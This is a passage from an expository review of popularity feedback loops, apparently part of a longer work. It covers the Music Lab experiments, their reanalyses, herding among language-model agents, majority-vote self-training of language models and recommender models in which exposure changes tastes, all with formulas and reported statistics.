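With many items, a steeper rule can also help good items by directing attention away from poor ones. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, ran simulations of a million choices each in a market whose items have qualities spread evenly between zero and one. At each step, a user chooses by popularity with a fixed probability and otherwise in proportion to quality. When users choose by popularity, they pick the item ranked r-th in popularity with probability proportional to r^(−α), so a larger α concentrates attention on the most popular items.

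If users ignore popularity, the average quality of the chosen items is about 2/3, because they still often choose mediocre items. If users follow only popularity, it is about 1/2, the same as for random choice. Average quality was highest with α = 1 and about 40% of choices based on popularity. With α = 2, the ranking settled before quality-based choices had identified the best items. When α was small, any weight on popularity lowered average quality, because popularity-based choices were too spread out across items to strengthen the signal from quality.

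*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about steepness. In its model, users inspect K items, drawn with the same r^(−α) weights, and always choose the best of them. When α = 0, inspecting two items is enough for popularity to match quality in the long run. When α is between zero and one, users may have to inspect a disproportionately large number. When α is above one, a small K is usually enough again, although the best item increasingly monopolises the market.

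A mild bias toward top-ranked items can be worse than a strong one. Suppose a list has 100 items, with the second-best ranked first and the best ranked second, and each user inspects two. With α = 1, users see both of these items only about 4% of the time. The second-best item wins about 31% of choices and the best 19%, so the wrong order persists. With α = 3, users see both about 61% of the time, and the best item wins by 63% to 37%. The stronger bias does less damage here because users compare the two best items more often. In Nematzadeh and colleagues' model, by contrast, users who choose by popularity do not judge quality.

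Gaeta and colleagues' result therefore depends on people inspecting more than one item. When they added users who always pick the most popular item, popularity matched quality less well. Once such users were common enough, the other users could not restore the match, however many items they inspected.

Ranked lists can also favour a kind of item because it is rare. Suppose 52% of people want A posts and 48% want B posts, but the list has 17 A posts and only 3 B posts. If people spread their clicks evenly over the kind they want, each A post gets about 3% of clicks and each B post gets 16%. The B posts rise to the top, where they also collect clicks from people who don't mind which kind they see. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) proves that this effect occurs in a model where each step up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by a constant factor, one kind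 is clearly rarer than the other, and most people are indifferent. In the paper's simulations, it also occurs when most people have a preference.

Germano and colleagues tested the effect with 786 people, each of whom chose one of 20 buttons for cat or dog pictures. The dog pictures started at the bottom. In lists that reordered themselves by clicks, 3 dog pictures attracted 71% of clicks and 17 attracted only 53%. In lists with a fixed order, the figures were 27% and 44%. The difference between reordering and fixed lists is good evidence that reordering helped the dog pictures. The comparison between 3 and 17 dog pictures is weaker, because each reordering list was run only once, with about 100 people, and a few early clicks could have changed the result. Simulations with parameters estimated from the data gave a similar pattern, with 76% for 3 dog pictures and 46% for 17.

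### Majority votes among a language model's own answers

Some methods for training language models also use a majority rule, but the votes come from the model, not from users. In test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes, a model answers the same question several times. Without being given the right answer, the training procedure treats the most frequent one as correct and rewards the samples that match it. The model eventually settles on one answer to each question, which is often wrong when the question is hard. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that the model settles on each answer.

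The model has a score, or logit, for each answer, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between those answers. In each step, the procedure draws a group of G answers. If answer i appears N_i times and the most frequent answer makes up a fraction f of the group, the basic update changes the score of answer i by

$$\eta\,\frac{N_i}{G}\left(\mathbf{1}[i\text{ is the most frequent}] - f\right),$$

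where η is the step size and the bracketed indicator is one for the most frequent answer and zero for the others. Suppose only two answers are in play and G = 8. A vote of five to three widens the score gap in favour of the winner by 0.47η. A unanimous vote changes nothing. A four-four tie changes the gap by 0.5η, the largest possible amount, in a direction that the procedure picks at random.

Near an even split, these random pushes compete with the tendency of the more probable answer to win the vote. Once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most votes and the gap grows. Hwang and colleagues proved that for small steps, the runner-up's chance of winning approaches

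$$\Pr\left(Z > \frac{\text{initial score gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ̄ combines the noise of all votes, with later noise counting for less. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for the majority-of-three feed, where B's chance depended on how far the feed started from the boundary relative to the noise.

The constant σ̄ has a simple form when there are only two answers. If they start at 52% and 48% and η = 0.1, the runner-up wins about 35% of the time with G = 4, 30% with G = 8 and 22% with G = 32. A larger group makes the leading answer more likely to win each vote, but it does not shrink the random pushes near a tie, because a close vote still produces almost the largest possible update. Smaller steps protect the leader even more. With G = 8, reducing η to 0.01 lowers the runner-up's chance to about 5%. Neither change helps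 if the leading answer is wrong. Of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues used for one of their models, 113 had a wrong answer in the lead and the right one in second place.

In a real network, a change that raises one answer's score also shifts the others. When training lowers the scores of the less likely answers, it can also lower the score of one of the two leaders. The boundary between the two outcomes then moves away from an exact tie, so an answer that starts slightly ahead can be more likely to lose. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between the scores before training. They found that a formula that ignored these links fitted the results only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40.

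Their experiments used three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options. Before training, they simulated the process for each question and fixed the predictions. They counted a question as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. The predictions had smaller squared errors than those of a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes. For the largest language model, the average was 0.117, compared with 0.183 for the fitted model. The predicted probabilities were better for ranking the questions than as exact odds. They were too cautious for the largest model and too confident for the two smaller ones.

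In the runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in on one answer, and none later switched to another. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, and the training left out several common features, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training on many questions at once made early leads less secure. In sets of 64 questions, the initially leading answer won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%. The prediction for the same questions without shared training was 83%. Questions that lock in early change the scores for the others, so which answer wins a question can depend on the other questions in the set.

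## What experiments with people and language models found

The outcome of a single market can't show whether the winner won because people preferred it or because of early luck. For example, in a feed with 10 likes per round and approval rates of 52% for A and 48% for B, B wins 31% of the time. If a researcher ran eight copies of that feed with separate but similar audiences, each option would have a 95% chance of winning at least once, and the mixed results would show that luck mattered. With 100 likes per round, A would almost certainly win all eight.

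Agreement between copies doesn't prove that people prefer the winner, because the copies might share a head start or a biased exposure rule. Researchers also need a group of people who choose without learning what others chose, since their choices measure preference directly.

### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, combined both methods in the Music Lab, an online experiment. Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experiment randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where all download counts started at zero. These participants also saw how many times earlier participants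 in their world had downloaded each song.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. The second time, with 7,192 people, the songs in the eight worlds were listed from most to least downloaded. The grid tests the effect of seeing the download counts, and the list adds the effect of a better position.

To measure how much the worlds disagreed, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of downloads in each world, m, and averaged the differences over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

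$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|.$$

They call U unpredictability. It is zero if each song's share is the same in every world. Multiplying U by 24 gives the average fraction of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make one world's result match another's.

A song's popularity would vary somewhat between worlds by chance, even if nobody paid attention to the download counts. Participants downloaded just over one song each on average, so each world had only about 17 downloads per song in the first experiment and 21 in the second. As a baseline, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the group that saw no counts into two halves of about 700 people, measured the same difference between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

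In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of such inequality, is zero when all songs have equal shares and close to one when a single song has all the downloads. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* for a comparison with language models. They report that the counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.15 with the grid and by 0.31 with the ranked list.

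The comparison between grid and list is less well controlled than the comparisons within each experiment, because the two experiments ran one after the other with different people. Women made up 36% of the participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

Preference still mattered, since Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Hashemi and colleagues reported that the correlation between a song's share in a world and its share in the group without counts was 0.74 for the grid and 0.56 for the list.

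The counts mainly changed what people listened to. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it and found that social influence affected only the decision to try it. The two-option feed rests on the same assumption.

### Inverted counts and later downloads

Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts in a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). After a start-up period, the most downloaded song in two worlds swapped its list position and displayed count with the least downloaded song, the second with the 47th, and so on. Salganik and Watts found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, although Hashemi and colleagues note that the songs with the strongest appeal eventually recovered.

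Van de Rijt reanalysed the 24 swapped pairs. In 20 of them, the swap had put ahead the song that people who saw no counts judged worse. In all 20, the worse song then received a smaller fraction of the pair's new downloads than of the pair's displayed downloads, so its relative lead shrank. The swap had moved the best song from the top of the list to the bottom, but among later participants it got 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with the original finding. False popularity brought songs more downloads than they would otherwise have had, but too few to maintain the false lead.

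In the original Music Lab worlds, too, later downloads followed preference more closely than earlier ones. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half's song ranking with the ranking from the group that saw no download counts. The average correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78 with the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the list. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

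Because each half contains few downloads, even people who ignored the counts would not reproduce the ranking exactly. Random samples of the same size from the group without counts had correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half. Compared with those samples, the grid worlds had almost fully recovered, while about a third of the original gap remained in the list worlds. Van de Rijt suggests that early participants missed the best songs because nobody could try all 48, and that the counts later led people to better ones.

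Salganik and colleagues, by contrast, expected similar results from a longer run with more participants, because unpredictability and inequality had become fairly stable by the end of both experiments. However, their measures use all downloads since the start, so early luck still affects them after people begin to choose differently. The measures also reflect how successful a song was, not only its rank. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerated the success of good songs by varying amounts, and disputes only that it had the lasting effect of putting worse songs above better ones.

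### Early advantages assigned at random

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a 2013 experiment in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments on a real website similar to Reddit to start with an extra up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote. The extra up-vote made further up-votes more likely, so the advantage tended to grow. The down-vote led to more down-votes but also to enough up-votes to cancel them, and the net result did not differ significantly from that of untouched comments.

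In one of several online experiments published in 2014, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues made zero, one or four donations to projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter that had not yet received any. Projects given four donations went on to receive 8.16 times as many further donations as those given none, and 1.91 times as many as those given one. The first donation therefore multiplied later donations by about 4.3 (8.16/1.91), more than the next three combined. The 1.91 ratio was not statistically distinguishable from 1, and the three groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal.

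The same team gave zero, one or four positive ratings to good product reviews on the site Epinions. Reviews given four then received 1.19 times as many positive ratings from other users as reviews given none, but 0.91 times as many as reviews given one.

Whether these advantages grew depends on how they are measured. On Kickstarter, the absolute gap widened because the favoured projects received more new donations in addition to the artificial ones, but the relative lead shrank. If people donated in proportion to past donations, a project with four donations would receive four times as much new support as a project with one, and the ratio between them would stay at four. The actual ratio was 1.91. On Epinions, a lead of four ratings to one produced no further gain.

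None of these items competed for a fixed number of showings, as A and B do in the feed. One project's extra donations did not necessarily reduce another's. The experiments therefore measure how strongly people respond to popularity, but not what happens when a service also uses popularity to decide what they see.

### Responses that rise with popularity but fall short of it

To compare such results, van de Rijt expressed them as points on a response curve. Each point pairs the popularity that people saw with the share of people who then chose the popular option. The table lists most of these points. Each promoted option was equal or inferior to its alternative.

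| Task | Share of earlier choices for the promoted option | Share of the next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching line lengths, everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, one other person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| The same, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions that show many or few signatures | 99% | 52% |
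| Kickstarter, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Epinions, four ratings against one | 80% | 48% |
| Rating two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Rating a wine with vinegar in it above one without | 88% | 17% |

In every study that measured two levels of popularity, the higher level led to more support. The response was always smaller than the popularity that caused it, so all the points lie below the diagonal, where, as Franchini notes, a share tends to fall. In the petition experiment, displaying more than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the chance that someone signed only from 62% to 67%.

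The petition, Kickstarter and Epinions rows are less direct evidence than the others, because nobody in those studies chose between the two items. Van de Rijt calculated the shares from two separate groups. The table also shows only one or two points on each curve, so a share could still get stuck at a crossing between them.

Van de Rijt therefore ran an experiment long enough to follow the whole path, asking 5,068 people recruited online seven questions with two possible answers each, such as which of two wallpapers or pieces of music they preferred. Among people who saw no counts of earlier choices, the less popular answer received 31% to 41% of choices. A much larger group saw counts that began with a false lead for that answer, giving it about 93% of 107 to 147 invented choices. Each participant's real choice then updated the count.

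About half of the first 100 people chose the falsely promoted answer. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants preferred the other answer on all seven questions. By the end, the promoted answer had lost its false lead and was behind on every question. Over the whole experiment, the promoted answers received 34% to 43% of real choices, close to their shares among people who saw no counts. Another 534 people saw true counts that started at zero, and the better-liked answer also won all seven questions in that group. The loop thus reached the same winner from very different starting points, which the French viewing figures could not show.

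These numbers give a rough estimate of the curve's slope. While the first 100 people chose, the promoted answer's displayed share fell from 93% to about 75%, averaging 82%. Later participants saw an average of about 45%, and around 38% of them chose the promoted answer. A 37-point difference in displayed popularity thus changed choices by about 12 points, a slope of roughly 0.3. At that slope, a lead under accumulation halves each time the record grows by a factor of about 2.7. In the feed, the record must grow by a factor of about 8,200 to halve B's small remaining share.

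The preferences in this experiment were also much stronger than in the feed. The better-liked answers led by 19 to 38 percentage points when people saw no counts, compared with 4 points for A in the feed. The condition of Gelastopoulos and colleagues implies that a ten-point jump in favour of whichever option has the majority could not have kept the less-liked answer ahead on any of van de Rijt's questions, but could keep the less-liked option ahead when people are split 52% to 48%.

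### When popularity also restricts the choice

In all of these experiments, people could still choose the unpopular option. Van de Rijt added another group of 550 people, in which the counts started with the same false lead but popularity also affected which answers people could choose. For each new choice, the system drew two earlier choices at random. If they differed, a participant saw both answers and chose between them. If they were the same, the system recorded that answer automatically.

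Let y be the share of recorded choices for the less-liked answer, and let c be the probability that a participant who sees both answers picks it. Two draws of this answer have probability y², and a mixed pair has probability 2y(1 − y). The expected difference between this answer's share of new choices and its current share is therefore

$$y^2 + 2y(1-y)c - y = y(1-y)(2c-1).$$

This has the same form as the drift in the feed with proportional exposure, but 2c − 1 replaces the preference advantage. The less-liked answer gains if more than half of the people who see both choose it, and loses otherwise.

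On five of the seven questions, between 35% and 43% of participants chose it. On the other two, 53.6% chose it for the question about an election and 55.1% for the one about green ideas. Van de Rijt counts these two as lock-in, since the other answer would become less and less likely to appear. But with 550 people, chance could explain the election result, which is 1.7 standard errors above half, compared with 2.4 for green ideas.

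The record on the other five questions was also slow to correct. If c stays at 40% and there is no noise, an answer that starts with 93% of the record still has about 88% after 550 people have made a real choice. With open access, 550 choices would have brought it down to a little over half. People's judgement was similar in both cases, but with restricted access the system made most of the recorded choices automatically, so most did not reflect that judgement.

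Van de Rijt concludes that the urge to follow the crowd rarely keeps a worse option on top, and that researchers should look for what prevents people from trying the alternatives. The ranked Music Lab list is an intermediate case, since people could scroll down to any song but usually tried only a few.

### Thirteen language models in the Music Lab

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with language models instead of people. They tested 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each and 168,480 in total. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own persona, which specified an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres. They generated 48 new songs with the AI music tool Suno, so that the models would not know them from training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics.

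Each agent picked four titles from the full list, read those four lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn. For every model, 1,440 agents saw no counts. Agents in another eight worlds, with 720 agents each, saw the counts beside titles in random order, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In eight more worlds, under strong influence, the titles were sorted by count and the agents were told so in their instructions.

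To measure how far a world departed from the model's independent choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where p_i is a song's share of recommendations in the world and q_i is its share among agents that saw no counts. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence, where it was 1.19. If the logarithm is the natural one, this means that a typical recommendation went to a song with about 3.3 times its independent share.

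Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

Parallel worlds of the same model often favoured different songs. For the eight non-reasoning models, unpredictability was 0.029 under strong influence and 0.003 without counts. Multiplying by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to make one world match another, which is about 70% under strong influence and 7% for two random groups of independent agents. Under strong influence, people's unpredictability was less than half that of these models. Reasoning models were on average only modestly less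 predictable than people, and under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

Hashemi and colleagues also examined how well the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of the remaining 690. The table gives correlations between song shares for some of the populations.

| Population | With independent choices, weak | With independent choices, strong | First 30 with later choices, weak | First 30 with later choices, strong |
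|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Early and later agents share the same model's preferences, so the correlations in the last two columns could be high even if later agents did not follow earlier ones. Comparison with the first two columns shows that, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than independent choices did for all 13 models. Under weak influence, this held for every model except GPT-5. In the extreme case of Gemma 3 4B, the later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, although that ranking was only weakly related to what the model recommended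 when it was shown no counts.

For people, the first 30 participants were the better predictor only with the ranked list. Part of the contrast with the models probably comes from the amount of data, since a small sample predicts later shares poorly even if everyone follows the crowd. In the grid experiment, 30 people made about 35 downloads in total, fewer than one per song, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

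The models also showed much less self-correction than people. Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test, which compares how closely the earlier and later halves of each world's record match independent choices. The match improved in 15 of 16 human worlds, but for models the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. A model such as GPT-5 had little to correct because its recommendations stayed near its independent choices throughout, while models like Gemma 3 4B moved far from theirs and mostly did not move back. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so it is unknown whether correction would have come later.

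More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with a composite benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its rank correlation with divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.72. The sample was only thirteen models, and the more capable ones also differ in size, training and whether they reason before answering, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to capability. The researchers expect susceptibility in simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but think it could rise again if tasks become harder and agents can argue with or reward each other.

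Two checks suggest that the pattern does not depend on details of the set-up. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, did not reduce the effect in non-reasoning models. When agents could read 12 lyrics instead of four, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020. Reading more songs lets an agent rely more on its own judgement, much as access to both answers did for van de Rijt's participants.

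The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between models because people and agents did different tasks. People listened to music by real bands, chose how many songs to try and decided whether to keep a copy. Agents read lyrics, always assessed four songs and recommended them to others. People in the weak condition saw a grid, while agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark and call for a study in which people do the same task as the agents.

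People strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most models did not. Some of the human response to the ranked list was therefore to position rather than to the counts, which probably makes people look more susceptible to the counts than they are. This does not affect the weak condition, where the order was random for both people and models and the gap between them was wider.

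### When participants also create the options

The Music Lab kept its songs fixed, but Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, let participants add new options to the market. Their 1,008 participants made black-and-white pictures on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels. Each participant saw the 12 latest pictures in a market, picked one, changed between one and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market. The researchers asked participants to make pictures that later participants would pick. They ran 128 markets for 60 turns each. In half of the markets, participants could see how often earlier participants had picked each picture. Each of these markets was paired with one that started from the same picture but showed no counts.

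When people saw the counts, pictures in the same market were more alike in their pixels, their ancestry and what they appeared to depict. The Gini coefficient for how often people picked each picture was 0.69 with counts and 0.61 without. Markets with counts also moved away from their earlier pictures more slowly.

No single picture could lock in, because each disappeared from view after 12 turns, but its descendants could take over. Even without counts, chance would eventually leave a market with descendants of only one of its 12 pictures, as in the model of YouTube with a ten-video history. People who pick the most popular picture speed this up. Gautheron and colleagues estimated that, with counts, picking a popular picture mostly replaced random choice. Choices based on the pictures themselves, about half of the total, did not become noticeably rarer.

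The counts also affected what people drew. Participants who saw them changed fewer pixels. Their odds of turning a picture into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18% higher. Participants may have been responding directly to the counts, or people may simply make smaller changes to the kinds of pictures that become popular. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

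A new group of people judged pictures from the first 48 turns to be less creative and less attractive if they came from markets with counts than from markets without them. In the last 12 turns, the difference shrank or reversed, though the reversal could be due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues offer a simple model in which each picture has features that are either right or wrong. Large changes improve a picture quickly while most of its features are wrong, but usually make it worse once most are right. If the model is correct, popularity counts slow the search for good pictures and then help protect the ones that people have found.

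### Evidence for the three views

No single option took over in any of the human experiments. Van de Rijt's group with restricted access came closest, since two less-liked answers were on course to exclude their rivals. Language models concentrated their recommendations far more than people did, but no single song dominated. Under strong influence, non-reasoning models had an average Gini coefficient of 0.84, the same as if eight of the 48 songs shared all recommendations equally. Without counts, the coefficient was 0.40, which corresponds to 29 songs sharing them equally.

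The view that early leads persist fits most of the language-model results better, since parallel worlds diverged early and then mostly stayed that way. This view also fits the slow recovery of the ranked Music Lab worlds and the 88% share that a false lead would retain under restricted access. In both human cases, people's preferences still tended to reduce the lead, but many people never encountered the better option.

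The strongest evidence that the loop corrects itself comes from experiments in which people could see all the options and clearly preferred one. Under those conditions, even a false lead of 93% disappeared within a few thousand choices. The corrections in the Music Lab were less complete. The experiments with language models show that a population may not correct itself, even when every title is visible, if its members give popularity enough weight.

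All of this evidence concerns preferences large enough to detect with a moderate number of people. To detect a preference of 52% to 48% with the usual 80% chance of success, a researcher would need about 4,900 people who choose without seeing counts, and van de Rijt had 529. Many of the 48 songs in the Music Lab must have been nearly tied, but about 20 downloads per song in each world were too few to show reliably which song in such a pair people preferred. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often the slightly less-liked of two options wins, which is the case where chance should matter most according to the models.

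## Whether exposure changes the preferences being sampled

In the calculations so far, people like A 52% of the time and B 48% of the time, however often they see each. But exposure may change these preferences. Someone who sees mostly A posts may come to like them more, or may tire of them. In either case, the service influences the preferences it samples.

### A feed in which familiarity raises approval

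Suppose each kind of post gains one percentage point of approval for every ten points of exposure above an even share, and loses as much below it:

$$a(x) = 0.52+\kappa\left(x-\tfrac12\right),\qquad b(x) = 0.48-\kappa\left(x-\tfrac12\right),\qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

B's formula has a minus sign because B loses exposure when A gains it. To keep the example simple, tastes adjust at once.

As A nears full exposure, its approval rises to 57% and B's falls to 43%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 14. With a noiseless replacement update, A goes from an even start to 99% of exposure in 24 rounds, compared with 58 rounds when tastes are fixed.

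The same effect can turn people against A. When A has 30% of exposure, people like both kinds equally, and below that they like B more. If B starts with 90% of exposure, the original preference is reversed: people like B 52% of the time and A 48%, and B takes over. With fixed tastes, A would have reached half of exposure in 28 rounds. B can keep a lead through this effect only if κ is above 0.04. Noise can also push A's exposure below 30%. With 100 likes per round and an even start, Kimura's method gives B about a 4% chance of taking over, compared with 0.03% under fixed tastes.

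Now suppose people like both kinds 50% of the time when exposure is equal. If y = 2x − 1 is A's lead in exposure, one round changes it to

$$y_{\text{new}} = \frac{(1+\kappa)\,y}{1+\kappa y^2},$$

so a small lead grows by about 10% per round. An accidental lead of 52% to 48% becomes 99% to 1% in 50 rounds. By then people like A 55% of the time and B 45%, and a survey would find a clear preference for the winner that did not exist at the start. An exploration rate of 2% no longer brings the pair back to an even split, and one option keeps 94% of exposure. Under accumulation, a small lead grows only as n^0.1, so doubling it takes about a thousand times as many likes.

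If people tire of what they see often, κ is negative and the loop corrects itself. With κ = −0.1 and the original preference, A settles at 70% of exposure, where people like both kinds equally.

### Recommender models with changing tastes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study one person whose interest in each item is a number μ with no upper or lower limit. They call interest weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting value eventually exceeds every bound, even if it keeps coming back, and strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity.

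They proved that weak degeneracy is practically unavoidable for an item the person keeps seeing. Apart from a technical condition, it requires only that interest has some chance of rising when above a threshold and some chance of falling when below it. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and an average outward push that does not fade at extreme values.

In their simulations, the person sees five of 100 items at a time and clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the person's interest in that item. A click changes μ by a fixed amount δ, which is at most 0.01 and differs between items, and a pass changes it by −δ. At the largest δ, an item that the person clicks 73% of the time must be shown about 450 times to reach 99%. Interests became extreme fastest when the recommender always chose the items with the largest δ, and slowest when it chose at random. When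 a recommender used the person's exact interests, adding a little noise made them become extreme faster, because the noise helped it find items with larger δ.

Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item diverges, but their strong theorem implies this only for items with positive δ. About half the simulated items have negative δ, so a click lowers interest and a pass raises it. Interest in these items keeps returning to neutral, although it still counts as weakly degenerate because a rare run of chance outcomes will eventually carry it past any bound. When they applied their models to film ratings from the website MovieLens, the results were inconclusive and depended on how they measured interest.

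Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, keep opinions within limits. A person's opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and each news item takes a position p of either −1 or 1. After each headline, the opinion becomes

$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0+\beta\,o_t+\gamma\,p_t,$$

where o₀ is the original opinion and the three weights add up to one. The person clicks with probability (1 + op)/2. The recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far, except in a fraction ε of showings, which it divides evenly between the positions. In the long run, the average opinion is

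$$\frac{\alpha\,o_0\pm\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma},$$

with a plus sign if the recommender favours positive items.

In one of their settings, α and γ are both 0.15 and ε is 0.10. A person who starts neutral ends with an opinion of 0.45 or −0.45, and the two outcomes were about equally common in simulations. An original opinion of 0.04 corresponds to click probabilities of 52% for A and 48% for B. A person who starts with that opinion ends up clicking on A either 73.5% or 28.5% of the time, depending on which side the recommender settles on. Both outcomes are possible unless the original opinion is beyond ±0.9.

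The recommender in this model divides clicks by showings, which would remove B's exposure advantage in the original feed but doesn't prevent the split here, because the click rates themselves have changed. But if the service switched to random headlines, the average distortion would shrink by 30% with each one, so the opinion persists only as long as the recommender keeps reinforcing it.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analyse a recommender that represents each person and item as a list of numbers and predicts approval from how well the lists match. They assume that people like a well-matched item slightly more than the system predicts, and a poorly matched one slightly less. Each time the system corrects its prediction, the person's tastes move further in the same direction. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items'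 features vary enough, a person's tastes stay fixed only if the person has no preferences, and otherwise those preferences keep getting stronger.

The proof does not establish how fast preferences change. A preference with no resting point can almost stop changing, because in their formula the excess over the prediction fades quickly as the preference strengthens. For a single item with a feature value and learning rate of one and a sensitivity of 0.5 (the value used in many of their plots), predicted approval rises from 73% to 88% in about 50 steps but needs about 5,500 more to reach 95%.

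Kalimeris and colleagues also report a test on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people who had seen borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, in more than a quarter of the videos they watched over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the service multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. Compared with a control group of the same size, these people saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

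This is good evidence that the usual ranking showed these people more borderline content than was best even for engagement, but only weak evidence that exposure had changed their tastes, because the test did not measure how much they liked the videos before and after. Their tastes may have stayed the same, and the recommender may have overestimated how much they liked this content.

### Language models that learn from the people they influence

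Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs. In their formal model, N − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a new noisy measurement at every step. People report their beliefs to the language model, which combines them and broadcasts the result. The language model weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and people weight the language model's confidence by λ₂. Neither side corrects for the influence of its own earlier beliefs on the beliefs it receives.

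Each time confidence passes from people to the language model and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below one, the returning confidence shrinks with each pass and all estimates converge to the truth. If it is above one, the returning confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a value that is not exactly right. With 100 people, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above one.

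The final value may still be close to the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.11, the early errors largely average out, and the typical error of the final belief is about 3% of that of a single measurement. A bias that everyone shared would cause a larger error, but it would mislead the group even without feedback.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model. The agents held views on contested questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another instance of the same model that learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents received no new evidence and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority. In the Music Lab experiments, small models also followed the crowd much more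 than people did.

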